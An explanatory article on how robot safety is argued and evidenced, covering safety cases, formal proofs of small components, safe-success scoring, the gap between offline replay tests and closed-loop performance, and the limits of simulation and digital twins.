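# Simulation, Fault Injection and Physical Tests as Evidence of Robot Safety

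## Safety cases and the behaviour of a complete robot

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. In industries such as nuclear power and rail, the organisation that wants to use a machine writes the safety case and regulators examine it. For robots, some of the evidence is mathematical proof that a piece of software can never do a certain thing. Much of the rest comes from tests. Engineers replay recorded sensor data through the robot's software, run the robot in simulation, introduce faults on purpose and record the effects (fault injection), and test the physical robot in controlled experiments.

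Tests matter this much because the hazard comes from the robot's *integrated behaviour*, or what the assembled machine does when sensing, software, timing, mechanics, surroundings and people act together. Good mathematical models exist for parts of this behaviour, but no single model covers all of it.

### Claim, argument and evidence

*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes a small four-wheeled robot that drives around a room containing radioactive material and photographs each inspection point on a list. A conventional control system drives the robot. A separate safety system, a software agent, monitors whether the robot complies with a set of safety properties and takes corrective action if it does not. The developers verify this agent using formal methods, which rely on mathematical proof.

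In an invented example, one branch of the safety case for such a robot claims that it never hits a container of radioactive material while it inspects the room. The argument is that a collision would require both a control system that drives the robot at a container and a safety system that fails to stop it in time. By this argument, the second cannot happen because the agent orders a stop whenever the measured distance falls below one metre, and the robot can brake from top speed in less than that, even allowing for sensor error. The evidence is a proof about the agent, braking tests on the floor of the room, and measurements of the error in the lidar (a laser distance sensor). A full case has many such branches, with large claims resting on smaller ones.

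Abeywickrama and colleagues also list assumptions about the mission, including that radiation in the room stays stable once the robot is inside. If radiation rises and the lidar starts to misread, the proof about the agent and the record of the braking tests are still correct, but the claim no longer follows from them. This is why the report, which records a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, calls for a safety case to be explicit about its assumptions about the system and its environment.

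### Four kinds of evidence

The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) sorts the evidence for claims like this into four kinds and gives each a main limit.

Formal evidence is a proof that an explicit mathematical model has a given property under stated assumptions. The proof covers every case in the model, including cases that no tester would think to try, but it applies to the real robot only if the model is accurate enough. If the real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones, for example, the robot may not have the proved property.

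Statistical evidence is an estimate of a probability or rate, with its uncertainty, under a stated sampling method. One example is an upper bound on how often the inspection robot overshoots its stopping point when starting positions are drawn at random from the map. Such evidence is limited by how well the sample represents actual use. If the robot in service nearly always starts from the charging station, the bound applies to conditions that rarely occur.

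Empirical evidence is recorded behaviour of a system or its parts under controlled tests. It is limited to the conditions tested, so braking tests on a dry floor don't show how a robot brakes on a wet one. The same runs can provide both empirical and statistical evidence. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) classifies each study by the strongest safety claim it directly supports, and counts it as empirical if it offers observed behaviour without a formal or probabilistic guarantee. Five hundred braking tests at spots an engineer happened to pick are therefore empirical evidence, but if the spots are drawn from a stated distribution, the tests can also support a statistical estimate.

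Operational evidence consists of records of task outcomes, interventions, near misses and failures in real use, so the conditions are not artificial. These records are hard to interpret without knowing the robot's exposure, meaning how long it operated and in what conditions. A year without an accident may mean that the robot is safe, that it worked for only forty hours, that the operators were lucky, or that they kept it away from difficult areas.

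### Why the behaviour of the whole resists formalisation

A robot's *policy* is the function that turns its observations into actions. Engineers used to write policies by hand, but many current robots run on a learned policy, which is often a trained neural network. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bottle on the shelf", and outputs robot actions. RT-2, OpenVLA and π0 are well-known examples. According to the review of earlier work in *LEAP* (2026), a paper on verifiable robot control, these models learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing the task correctly.

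A learned policy therefore has no complete specification, because the demonstrations show what to do but don't list what the robot must avoid. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that gets a bottle onto the shelf by slamming it in, or that knocks a salt shaker off the counter on the way. A test that checks only whether the goal was reached would pass both. *LEAP* adds that an invalid action by such a policy becomes apparent only after the robot has tried it and failed. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to score robot behaviour, attributes the problem to the physical world, which lacks the well-defined and easily checked criteria of success that mathematics and code have.

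Contact is hard to simulate accurately. Repulsion between atoms keeps a cup from sinking into a table, and friction comes from microscopic bumps that stick, deform and interlock. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, explain that simulating these processes directly is intractable at the scale of a robot. Practical models reproduce only the two visible effects: surfaces do not pass through each other, and sliding surfaces lose energy. Some simplifications that make the equations easier to solve also produce artefacts, such as objects that lift off a surface or creep along it when they should stay still. When the equations allow several solutions, the result depends on which one the solver selects.

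*Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data* (Ma and Rodriguez, 2018) analyses an experiment in which a robot arm pushed a block 150 mm in a straight line at 20 mm per second, then dragged it back roughly to the centre and pushed it again, 2,000 times on each of four surfaces. Every push was identical relative to the block, so a standard friction model predicts a single path, but the block ended up in widely scattered places, sometimes in separate clusters.

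Ma and Rodriguez found that most of the scatter arose because friction on these surfaces depended on the direction of sliding, and the block's starting orientation varied from push to push. Once they took the orientation into account, the outcome was nearly repeatable, except that two of the plastics probably wore down over hundreds of pushes, so their friction drifted. They call the variability "explainable but inevitable in practice". A good model of a surface is possible after a few thousand pushes on that surface, but a household robot will meet surfaces that nobody has tested.

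The delays of a robot's components add up, and several can grow at once. Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, and each component meets its own deadline: 50 milliseconds for the camera, 150 for the program that detects people, 100 for the planner and 50 for the motor controller. These total 350 milliseconds, in which the robot covers about half a metre before the brakes engage. A crowded scene gives the detector more to process and the planner more obstacles to avoid, often on the same processor, which may slow down as it heats up. The long delays then occur together, when people are close. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists worst-case analysis that connects the network's computing time, communication, control and physical stopping distance as an open research problem.

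A robot's designer cannot control how the people around it behave. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) includes a case study of BERT 2, a robot that helps a person assemble a table. It hands over a table leg only when the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure are all right. But a person can meet all three conditions and then turn round because a colleague calls. To prove the handover safe, an engineer would need to assume limits on what the person may do next. Limits loose enough to be true of real people tend to leave the robot with very few actions it is allowed to take.

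Some requirements do not fit into formulas. Farrell and colleagues give "be polite and let people pass when culturally appropriate" as an example of a property that a designer might want but cannot easily define. Even simple requirements lose some of their meaning when written as formulas. Fan and colleagues needed a checkable version of "do not spill", and used the rule that a held object must tilt by less than 15 degrees while the robot carries it. This rule is too loose for a brim-full cup, which spills at a much smaller tilt, and needlessly strict for a sealed jar. They switch it off when the robot puts a bottle into a wine rack, because that task requires tilting the bottle. It is unclear what checkable rule could stand in for politeness.

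### No model, or a model too large to check

Removing the obstacles posed by people and by contact with unknown surfaces would require complete models of them, which do not exist. The neural network already has a complete model, because its weights define an exact mathematical function. A question such as "does any image in this set produce a speed command above the limit?" therefore has a definite answer, but that answer is difficult to compute.

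Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a competition in which each tool receives a network, a property and a time limit, and has to prove the property or find an input that violates it. The largest network in the benchmarks was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The networks in the vision-transformer benchmark, which are closer in architecture to a VLA, had only 68,000 to 76,000. OpenVLA has seven billion, about fifty times as many as the image classifier and some ninety thousand times as many as the largest of the vision transformers. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, report that many verification tools handle only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks, in which data passes once through a plain stack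 of layers. The best current policies use transformers and diffusion models. A diffusion model generates an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step.

The limit on network size may well rise. The tool that came second in the 2026 competition was built in two months with an AI coding agent. But a faster verifier would not remove the first obstacle, because the friction of an unmeasured floor would still be unknown. It would not solve the problem of a missing specification either, since even a network small enough to check completely needs a written requirement to check it against.

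### What engineers can still prove

A good deal remains provable if the object of the proof is small. Take a speed limiter, a few lines of code between the policy and the motors. If *v* is the speed that the policy requests and *L* is the limit, the limiter sends on

*v*_out = max(−*L*, min(*v*, *L*)).

If *v* is above *L*, the output is *L*; if *v* is below −*L*, the output is −*L*; otherwise *v* already lies between these limits, and the output is *v*. So the commanded speed never exceeds *L* in either direction. The proof holds for any policy, including one with seven billion parameters or one that chooses at random.

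The theorem holds only if *v* is a number. Computer arithmetic includes a special "not a number" value, which can result from dividing zero by zero. A carelessly written limiter lets this value through because every greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false. The theorem also covers only the commanded speed, which can differ from the speed of the wheels on a ramp if the brakes are weak.

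Larger proofs follow the same pattern. Wan and colleagues describe invariance certificates, which prove that a system starting inside a safe set of states stays there on every possible trajectory, and reachability checks, which compute whether the robot could touch an obstacle in any state it might reach during one planned movement. They stress that both guarantees hold only where the robot's estimate of its own state and the assumptions about how it moves are accurate. The nuclear inspection robot's developers verify its compact safety agent, so the safety argument relies less on proofs about the rest of the system.

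### How verified parts can form an unsafe whole

Proofs about components usually have the form "if assumption *A* holds, the component guarantees *G*", which Farrell and colleagues call the assumption/guarantee style. Joining two components also requires showing that nothing the first one does breaks the assumption of the second.

Suppose engineers have correctly proved two things about a two-legged robot that carries boxes. The first is that its balance controller keeps it upright as long as the leg motors have power. The second is that its fault monitor cuts power to all motors within 20 milliseconds of detecting a fault. A sensor then fails in mid-stride, the monitor cuts the power that the controller needs to keep the robot upright, and the robot falls onto the person beside it.

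*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out more generally that an immediate stop can itself be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or bearing a load. It calls the wider problem cross-layer non-compositionality, in which parts that are each capable, reliable or verified fail to make a trustworthy system because their assumptions, interfaces or constraints do not fit together. For the box-carrying robot, writing the two assumptions side by side would have revealed the clash. The problem is worse when nobody wrote the assumptions down, as when two "redundant" sensors share a power supply. Kim and colleagues describe another version of the problem, in which a formally verified plan does not guarantee safe contact. The steps can be in the right order while the gripper presses too hard.

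Mismatches like these tend to appear when somebody runs the assembled machine. In one case study that Farrell and colleagues summarise, engineers wrote 20 requirements for a robot arm designed to capture space debris. They used a program verifier and runtime monitors, then tested the arm in simulation and on a physical testbed. Some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation turned out not to match the limits of the hardware.

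### Four outcomes of a trial

Once engineers test the whole robot they have to score the runs, and whether the robot finished the task is only half of a score. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* crosses it with whether the robot committed an unacceptable violation, which gives four joint outcomes:

- Safe success: the robot completes the task without a violation.
- Safe failure: the robot does not complete the task, but nothing unsafe happens and the situation remains recoverable.
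- Unsafe success: the robot completes the task and breaks a safety requirement on the way.
- Unsafe failure: the robot fails at the task and also causes harm or unacceptable risk.

The *safe-success rate* is the number of safe successes divided by the number of trials. Suppose a robot tries 100 times to carry a cup from a counter to a table, with the invented results below.

| | No violation | Violation | Total |
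|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 68 | 17 | 85 |
| Task not completed | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

The ordinary success rate is 85% and the safe-success rate is 68%, a difference that comes from the 17 unsafe successes. The violation rate is 21% because it counts those 17 and the four unsafe failures. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation that uses the same quantities, warns against reading the violation rate alone, because a policy can keep it low by rarely acting or by failing before it reaches the dangerous part of the task. For example, a robot that never moves has a violation rate of 0%, but its safe-success rate is also 0%.

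The safe-success rate is also incomplete, because it does not measure how severe a violation is. Fan and colleagues point out that, under a force limit of 200 newtons, a contact of 201 newtons and an impact of 500 newtons each count as one violation.

Robot policies often complete tasks unsafely. Fan and colleagues added safety rules to existing VLA benchmarks and rescored them. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, but each broke a rule in 18 to 28% of its runs. On kitchen tasks, each policy broke at least one rule in 38 to 56% of its successful runs. These results come from simulation, and some of the rules are strict, such as the one against nudging a neighbouring object by more than 5 mm, so the figures are not injury rates. They still make it hard to treat a high success rate as evidence of safety.

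It is less clear whether more capable policies are also safer. In *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), another benchmark, the unsafe share of successful runs ranged from 12.5% for a version of OpenVLA to 37.5% for a policy called ACT, and the better-performing models tended to have smaller shares. In *RedVLA* (2026), the stronger model had the larger share, with unsafe successes making up 64% of runs for π0.5 and 36% for OpenVLA. But the *RedVLA* runs took place in scenes designed to provoke a violation, and its percentages are of all runs, so a model that seldom finishes the task cannot have a high percentage. The choice of denominator also changes the result in the table above, where the same 17 trials are 17% of all runs and 20% of the successful ones.

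## Evaluation on recorded data

The cheapest way to test a robot's software is to run it on sensor data that the robot or a similar one recorded earlier. This is an *open-loop* test, meaning that the software's outputs do not affect its later inputs. In a *closed-loop* test, the outputs drive a real or simulated robot, whose movement changes what its sensors pick up next.

### How the scoring works

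Engineers testing a person detector for a warehouse robot might start with a month of camera video. Annotators draw a box around every person in a sample of the frames. The detector processes the same frames without the boxes, and a program pairs each detection with a drawn box if the two overlap enough. An unpaired box counts as a miss and an unpaired detection as a false alarm. The engineers need both counts because a detector that reported people everywhere would have no misses but many false alarms.

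In an invented example, annotators draw 2,000 boxes around people, and the detector finds the person in 1,910 of them, a detection rate of 95.5%. The rate is 99% in daylight (1,485 of 1,500 boxes) and 85% at dusk (425 of 500). A safety case for a robot that works in the evening must use the 85% figure. The same log can give rates by distance, posture or type of object. The number of boxes can overstate the evidence, because all 500 dusk boxes may show the same person doing the same task.

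For a policy, the usual reference is what a person did in the same situation. Engineers hold some demonstrations back from training, feed the policy each recorded observation, and compare its action with the demonstrator's. A common score is the mean absolute error,

MAE = (1/*N*) Σ |*â*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ|,

where *a*ᵢ is the demonstrator's action in frame *i*, *â*ᵢ is the policy's action, and *N* is the number of frames. The action may be a car's steering angle or the joint positions of an arm. The score measures imitation, not harm. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, point out that merging left and merging right can have the same error even if one of them hits a car in the next lane.

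*Semantic safety* datasets test a model's judgement about situations that are dangerous because of what the objects are, such as a bottle of bleach among the cooking oils. Each item shows or describes one such situation, and the model judges whether some action would be acceptable. The score is the share of answers that match human labels. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark (2025) is a collection of such datasets, with situations generated from real scenes and hospital injury reports.

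A high score supports the claim that the model recognises these hazards when asked about them. But a robot putting groceries away is only told to "put the bottles on the shelf", and it responds with movements. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that most VLAs start from a model trained on web images and text and then learn actions from demonstrations. A correct answer in words doesn't show that the knowledge behind it affects the robot's motion.

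### A recording does not react

During a replay, the software's output doesn't affect the frames that follow. For example, a lane-keeping network might steer slightly too far left. If a human kept the car in the middle of the lane during the recorded drive, every frame shows a centred car, and the network makes the same small error each time. On the road, each error would shift the car a little further left and change the next image, until the network received images that are rare in its training data.

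Tests on recorded data also leave out other parts of integrated behaviour. An ordinary replay pauses until a slow detector finishes, so a delay in which a real robot would travel another half metre has no effect on the score. People in a recording cannot react to the robot being tested by stepping back or reaching for what it is holding. If a policy closes the gripper 5 mm too far to one side, the test records the 5 mm error but does not show whether the object would fall over.

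### How fast errors can grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a worst-case bound on this build-up for policies that learn by imitation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Assume that a task lasts *T* steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε, averaged over the situations that the expert encounters. Then

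*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *T*²ε,

where *J*(π) is the policy's expected total cost and *J*(π\*) is the expert's. The intuition is that the policy has *T* chances to make a first mistake, so the probability of one is at most *T*ε. After that mistake the robot may be in a situation that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 on every remaining step, of which there are at most *T*. Multiplying the two gives *T*²ε.

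Take a program that tracks whether a gripper is open or closed. At each step it decides whether the state has changed and updates its previous answer. Given a correct previous answer, it is wrong 1% of the time. A dataset test supplies the correct previous answer at every step, so over 100 steps it finds one mistake on average. When the program runs on its own answers, one mistake makes every later answer wrong until a second mistake happens to cancel it. For sequences of this kind, Ross and colleagues quote a formula for the expected number of mistakes:

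*T*/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(*T*+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

With ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100, it gives about 29 mistakes. It gives 0.52 mistakes over 10 steps and 1.86 over 20, so doubling the length of a short task multiplies the mistakes by about 3.6, close to the factor of four that quadratic growth implies.

In many tasks, mistakes are easier to correct. Ross and colleagues also prove that the extra cost is at most *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. On a wide, empty road, *u* is small because a driver can steer back to the middle in a few steps. It may be large for a robot carrying a tray of full glasses.

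In this second result, however, ε is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, and recordings of an expert contain few of those. DAgger, the training method that Ross and colleagues propose, collects them by letting the policy act and having the expert label each situation with the action the policy should have taken. The next version of the policy then learns from the enlarged dataset.

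### Steering networks that score well and leave the road

In 2018, Codevilla, López and colleagues compared the two kinds of test directly in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. They trained 45 steering networks and, at several points in training, scored each one on recorded driving and on 25 attempted trips through a town in a closed-loop simulator. An automated expert controlled the speed. With the usual single forward-facing camera, the correlation between squared steering error and success rate had a size of 0.39, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. The best alternative error formula reached 0.65. These figures cover only the better-scoring half of the networks, which tends to weaken a correlation. Still, of two networks with similar errors, one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them.

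The correlation for squared error rose to 0.77 when the recordings included two more cameras, which faced 30 degrees to the left and right. Their images resemble the view from a car that has drifted off course. This fits the theory, since the test now covered some of the situations that the expert had avoided.

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, tested two steering networks on 50 simulated scenarios, first offline on fixed image sequences and then in closed loop. A network passed the offline test if its average error was below 2.5 degrees, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. The first network passed offline but failed in closed loop in 22 scenarios, and the second did so in 17. Neither network ever failed offline and passed in closed loop. In one scenario the error stayed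 below one degree on every image, but the car ended up more than 1.5 metres off centre.

Two years later the same group repeated the experiment with three networks and 90 scenarios, in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021). The table sums the results across the three networks.

| | Failed in closed loop | Passed in closed loop | Total |
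|---|---|---|---|
| Passed offline | 150 | 44 | 194 |
| Failed offline | 74 | 2 | 76 |
| Total | 224 | 46 | 270 |

A bad offline result was informative, because 97% of the cases that failed offline also failed in closed loop. A good result gave very little information, since 77% of the cases that passed offline still failed in closed loop, compared with 83% of all cases. These networks drove badly in the simulator, so the percentages would differ for better ones. The researchers also looked for rules, based on factors such as weather and road type, to identify when an offline result could replace a closed-loop run, but no rule predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy.

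Aich and colleagues returned to the question with 82 models, many of them variants of one design, on 36 longer simulated routes. They measured driving quality by the share of the route completed, with deductions for collisions and other infractions. The two formulas that had done best with a single camera in 2018 reached correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with this measure. A new formula that gives more weight to frames where the network is uncertain reached 0.69, which still leaves about half of the variation in driving quality unexplained. They estimated uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much its output varied.

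### Robot arms that never start

The mismatch also appears on physical robot arms. *AutoEval* (2025) reports only a weak relation between action error and success rate across five manipulation policies. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) found a specific cause of the mismatch. A cheap arm had to pick up a green ball from between two red ones and drop it into a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations, scored 82 checkpoints (saved versions of a network) on 25 held-out demonstrations, and compared the scores with 930 runs on the real arm.

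Among the policies trained on 200 demonstrations, those with higher offline error generally succeeded more often. The rank correlation between error and success was +0.90, whereas a useful error measure would give a value near −1. The policy with the lowest error, a version of Diffusion Policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 runs, and in 96% of its runs the arm never left its rest position.

The demonstrations began with a short pause before the operator moved. The right action in those frames is to stay still, so a policy that never starts moving does well on them, and no frame shows an arm that has waited too long. Cowling removed the pauses from the data and retrained the policy. Success rose from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70, while the offline error increased slightly.

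The ranking is reversed partly because the scores cover different numbers of future steps. Diffusion Policy was scored over 24 steps and another policy over 100, and predictions get worse further ahead. But two of the policies were both scored over 50 steps and had nearly equal errors, 4.98 and 5.11, yet the first succeeded in 38% of runs and the second in 73%. Counting only the runs in which the arm started, the rates were 71% and 73%. The offline error was a fair guide to how well these policies did the task once they began it, but it didn't show that one of them often failed to start. These numbers come from one task on one arm and may not hold elsewhere, but any dataset made only of successful demonstrations has the same limitation.

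Error on recorded data can predict success better when it is measured only at the moments that decide the outcome. When an arm carries a bottle across a table, many paths are equally good, so a policy can differ a lot from the demonstrator without failing. During the grasp a small error matters, but the grasp takes up so few frames that it has little effect on the average. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent watch each held-out video and mark the stretches that decide the outcome. They computed the error only on those stretches, with some corrections for timing and for how the robot smooths its predictions. Across 27 policies in simulation, the rank correlation between error and success strengthened from −0.61 to −0.87. When only the amount of training data varied, the ordinary error wrongly rose with success (+0.90), while the new score fell as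 success rose (−0.70).

The improvement was less consistent on two real tasks where different people recorded the training and held-out demonstrations. For unplugging in unfamiliar surroundings, both scores tended to favor the worse policies, although that comparison involved only four policies. The new score is also limited as evidence of safety because it predicts task success. It discards the frames in which the arm is only carrying the bottle, even though the arm might knock the salt shaker off the counter during those frames.

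### Wrong labels, leaks and missing cases

Compounding matters less for a detector, but the result still depends on the quality of the data. Suppose that a detector misses 10 of 10,000 people, a true miss rate of 0.1%, and that the annotators have also drawn 100 boxes around coats on hooks. The detector correctly ignores the coats, but the test counts them as misses, so the measured miss rate is about 1.1%. Labels with a 1% error rate therefore cannot verify a required miss rate of 0.1%. It is more dangerous for an annotator to overlook a person in a dark corner, because if the detector overlooks the same person, the test records no miss.

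Careful checking reduces labeling errors. An audit of Cowling's experiment against camera recordings changed 27 of 1,340 outcome labels, or 2%. But policies and semantic safety questions may have no single right label. Operators fold towels differently, and reasonable people disagree about whether a robot should hand a nine-year-old a kitchen knife.

*Leakage* means that test material, or something nearly identical to it, was available during training. If engineers split a video's frames at random between training and test sets, a test frame may be a thirtieth of a second from a training frame, and a network that has memorised the video will score well. The usual remedy is to keep each recording entirely in one set. Cowling's scoring program does not run if a held-out demonstration appears in a model's training set. Leakage is harder to rule out for VLAs and for models that answer semantic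 safety questions, because their developers pretrain them on huge collections of web data, which may include a public test.

Even with a clean split, the test data can be too close to the training data. With 200 training demonstrations, the green ball in a held-out demonstration lay a median of 5 mm from its position in some training demonstration, and the lighting was similar. The room was dimmer when Cowling ran the real arm. The policy that hardly ever started did so in 2 of 50 runs in dim light, but the same checkpoints started in 16 of 50 runs in a brighter follow-up. The held-out demonstrations could not have revealed this sensitivity to lighting, because none of them was dim.

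Rare events are the hardest to cover. Aich and colleagues note that recorded driving is almost entirely uneventful, and the real test video for the networks that Ul Haq and colleagues studied contained only sunny weather. Averages over such data hide poor performance in the cases that matter. On a large set of real dashboard videos, Codevilla and colleagues found that three models predicted the driver's action with 78 to 83% accuracy overall and about 90% when the driver went straight, but only 32 to 51% in turns. Reporting turns separately reveals this difference, but separate reporting can't show how a model responds to a child running in front of the car if no video contains that event.

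### Why engineers use recorded data anyway

Recorded data can be reused with little time or labour. A workstation scored one of Cowling's smaller policies in about three minutes, whereas each run on the arm needed a person to reset the balls. Ul Haq and colleagues needed up to 20 to 30 minutes to simulate a single closed-loop scenario. Every version of the software can also be tested on the same frames, so if the score drops after an update, the update is the likely cause. Cowling recommends using offline error to decide when to stop training and to spot broken training runs, but not to choose between finished policies.

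Real recordings also contain the glare, dirt and motion blur that a simulator has to imitate. Ul Haq and colleagues matched simulated image sequences with similar real ones. One network's average error differed by more than 2.5 degrees in a third of the pairs, and it was always larger on the simulated images, so testing on simulated images alone would have made that network look worse than it was.

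Dataset tests are most useful for ruling a component out. They work well for detectors, because missing a person in a real image is an error no matter how the robot moves. They work less well for policies, because a policy that differs greatly from the demonstrator may just be doing the task in another good way.

For the warehouse robot, a detection rate of 85% at dusk is enough to rule out relying on the camera alone to stop for people in the evening. If a better detector reaches 99.9%, the engineers can use that figure in the safety case as long as the cameras, lighting and people resemble those in the recordings. They still have to show that a detection leads to braking and that the robot stops before it reaches the person, because the detection rate doesn't cover what happens after the detector's output.

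## Simulation and digital twins

Simulation lets engineers run closed-loop tests on a computer. For example, they can check whether the warehouse robot detects a person and stops in time, without anyone having to stand in front of it. A *digital twin* is a simulation built to match a particular physical system. A twin of the warehouse robot would use the measured friction of that warehouse's floor, the response of that robot's brakes and the positions of its cameras.

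### One simulated run

Pasch, Mirus and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario Execution for Robotics*, describe a test of a small wheeled robot in Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator. A text file sets up the scene. The robot starts in a maze, with a map of the maze and a goal about four metres away. When it comes within 0.4 metres of a chosen point on the way, the test program puts a box that isn't on the map in front of the robot. The trigger uses the robot's exact position from the simulator, not the robot's own estimate.

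Once the run starts, the simulator repeats a cycle. In the physics step, it adds up the forces on each body to get an acceleration *a*, then moves the body forward by a short time Δ*t*:

*v*_new = *v* + *a*Δ*t*,  *x*_new = *x* + *v*_newΔ*t*.

In a 2-millisecond physics step, a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second moves 3 mm. Where bodies touch, the simulator also solves for the contact forces that keep them from passing through each other. It then draws the image the camera would record and computes how far each lidar beam would travel before hitting something. The robot's software processes these sensor readings as if they were real and returns a command, such as a wheel speed. A model of the motors turns the command into forces, and the next physics step begins. The simulator usually takes many physics steps for each decision by the policy.

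Meanwhile the test program records the sensor data, commands and positions in a log called the trace. Pasch and colleagues' program starts the scenario only once every data stream it has to record is available. Afterwards, a *test oracle* (a rule or a person) determines whether the run broke a requirement. Here the run passes if the robot reaches the goal within 120 seconds, which it did after driving round the box. But the rule doesn't cover collisions, so a robot that shoved the box aside and reached the goal in time would also have passed.

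A simulator makes stricter oracles easy to write because it tracks every object's position and contacts. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 200 simulated household tasks for a robot arm, each with safety rules that are separate from the goal. One rule forbids carrying a container before its lid is on. A program translates this rule into a state machine that starts in "waiting", moves to "satisfied" if the lid goes on, and moves to "violated" if the robot carries the container away first. It can never leave "violated". The program updates the state at every step but lets the run continue, so it can also record runs that reach the goal but break a rule. A rule that was already broken before the robot touched anything doesn't count against the policy.

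These verdicts cover only the rules that somebody wrote. *MANIGUARD*'s rules concern spills, drops, toppled objects, forbidden contact and steps in the wrong order, so a gripper that presses too hard on a cup without dropping it breaks none of them. A model that can process images can assess aspects of behaviour that are hard to put into rules. *R2S-Eval* (2026) uses such a model to compare recorded runs and ranks policies by its preferences. The ranking shows which policy behaves better but doesn't give a violation rate that a safety case could use.

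### Software-in-the-loop and hardware-in-the-loop

In a *software-in-the-loop* test, the robot's software runs on an ordinary computer alongside the simulator. In a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, it runs on the robot's own controller board, which exchanges signals with a computer that simulates everything else. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot used in more than a million drones, planes and other vehicles, supports both. ArduPilot's *Simulation* page recommends software-in-the-loop testing to most users because it needs no vehicle hardware.

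Software-in-the-loop tests are quick to run in bulk because engineers can start hundreds of copies on rented computers and run the simulated clock faster than real time. ArduPilot's automatic test suite, for example, runs the clock at ten times real speed. Hardware-in-the-loop tests normally run no faster than the robot would, because a real controller board runs on its own clock.

In return, the board brings its actual processor, memory and device drivers into the test. This can show, for example, that a person detector that needs 40 milliseconds on a workstation needs 150 on the robot's own computer. But the sensors and motors are still simulated, so a dirty lens or a loose cable has no effect unless someone has added it to the model.

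Engineers can also leave physics out of a simulation. In *BT-Agent*, Hübel, Lilja and colleagues (2026) tested language models that direct a mobile robot. They used 161 tasks described entirely in text, with the robot's location and the objects it could see stored as entries in a record, and repeated 39 of them in a physics simulator. The text version allowed almost 11 times as many runs in the same time, which made it good for comparing the models' decisions. But in the text version, photographing an object always succeeded if the object was visible from the robot's location. In the physics simulator, the robot could fail to reach that location, and the vision model that had to find the object in a rendered image could miss or misidentify it.

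### Drone bugs that simulation can reproduce

*Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (Timperley, Afzal and colleagues, 2018) examined 228 bugs that ArduPilot's developers had fixed and found that only 10 needed physical hardware to trigger. The team had expected simulators to miss most real bugs because simulators simplify the world so much. Two researchers studied each fix independently, sometimes ran the faulty version, and judged what it would take to trigger the bug. Thirteen bugs needed several events to happen at once, and 22 depended on the surroundings, such as wind or a person throwing the plane into the air.

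Many of the bugs were simple mistakes in the program's logic. In one version, a missing line of code meant that a command to release the parachute also started a test that spins a motor. To reproduce this, a tester sends the parachute command while the drone is disarmed and checks whether it arms itself. The test does not need an accurate model of the air, but the parachute feature must be switched on for the bug to appear. In total, 81 of the bugs appeared only under particular settings, so running one default configuration many times would miss them.

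This is good evidence that engineers should simulate conventional control software before they fly it, but it doesn't show that simulation finds most of the dangerous bugs. The list contains only bugs that somebody had already found, and for many it was unclear whether they were found in flight or in a simulator, so the list may be missing bugs that no simulator can trigger. The autopilot also has a relatively simple control loop, so the result may not carry over to a robot with a learned policy.

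The count also gives every bug the same weight. In *Avis* (2021), a study of the autopilots ArduPilot and PX4, sensor-handling bugs made up 20% of all reported bugs but 40% of those that made the drone crash. A simulated flight with healthy sensors never runs the code that handles sensor failures, so testers have to make the sensors fail on purpose.

### Where the reality gap comes from

The *reality gap* is the difference between what a simulation predicts and what the physical robot does. It has several sources, and these distort different safety measurements.

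Contact and friction mainly affect forces, slips and spills. Suppose that an arm with an effective mass *m* bumps into a surface at speed *v*, and that the surface behaves like a spring of stiffness *k*. At the moment of greatest compression *x*, all the kinetic energy is in the spring, so ½*mv*² = ½*kx*². The peak force is then

*F* = *kx* = *v*√(*km*).

Simulators often make surfaces softer than real ones to keep the calculation stable, which lowers the peak contact force. When a 2 kg mass hits a surface at 0.5 metres per second, the peak force is 71 newtons if the stiffness is 10,000 newtons per metre and 224 newtons if it is 100,000. If the force limit is 200 newtons, a simulation that uses the lower stiffness in place of the higher one will miss the violation, and the robot may complete its task equally well in both cases.

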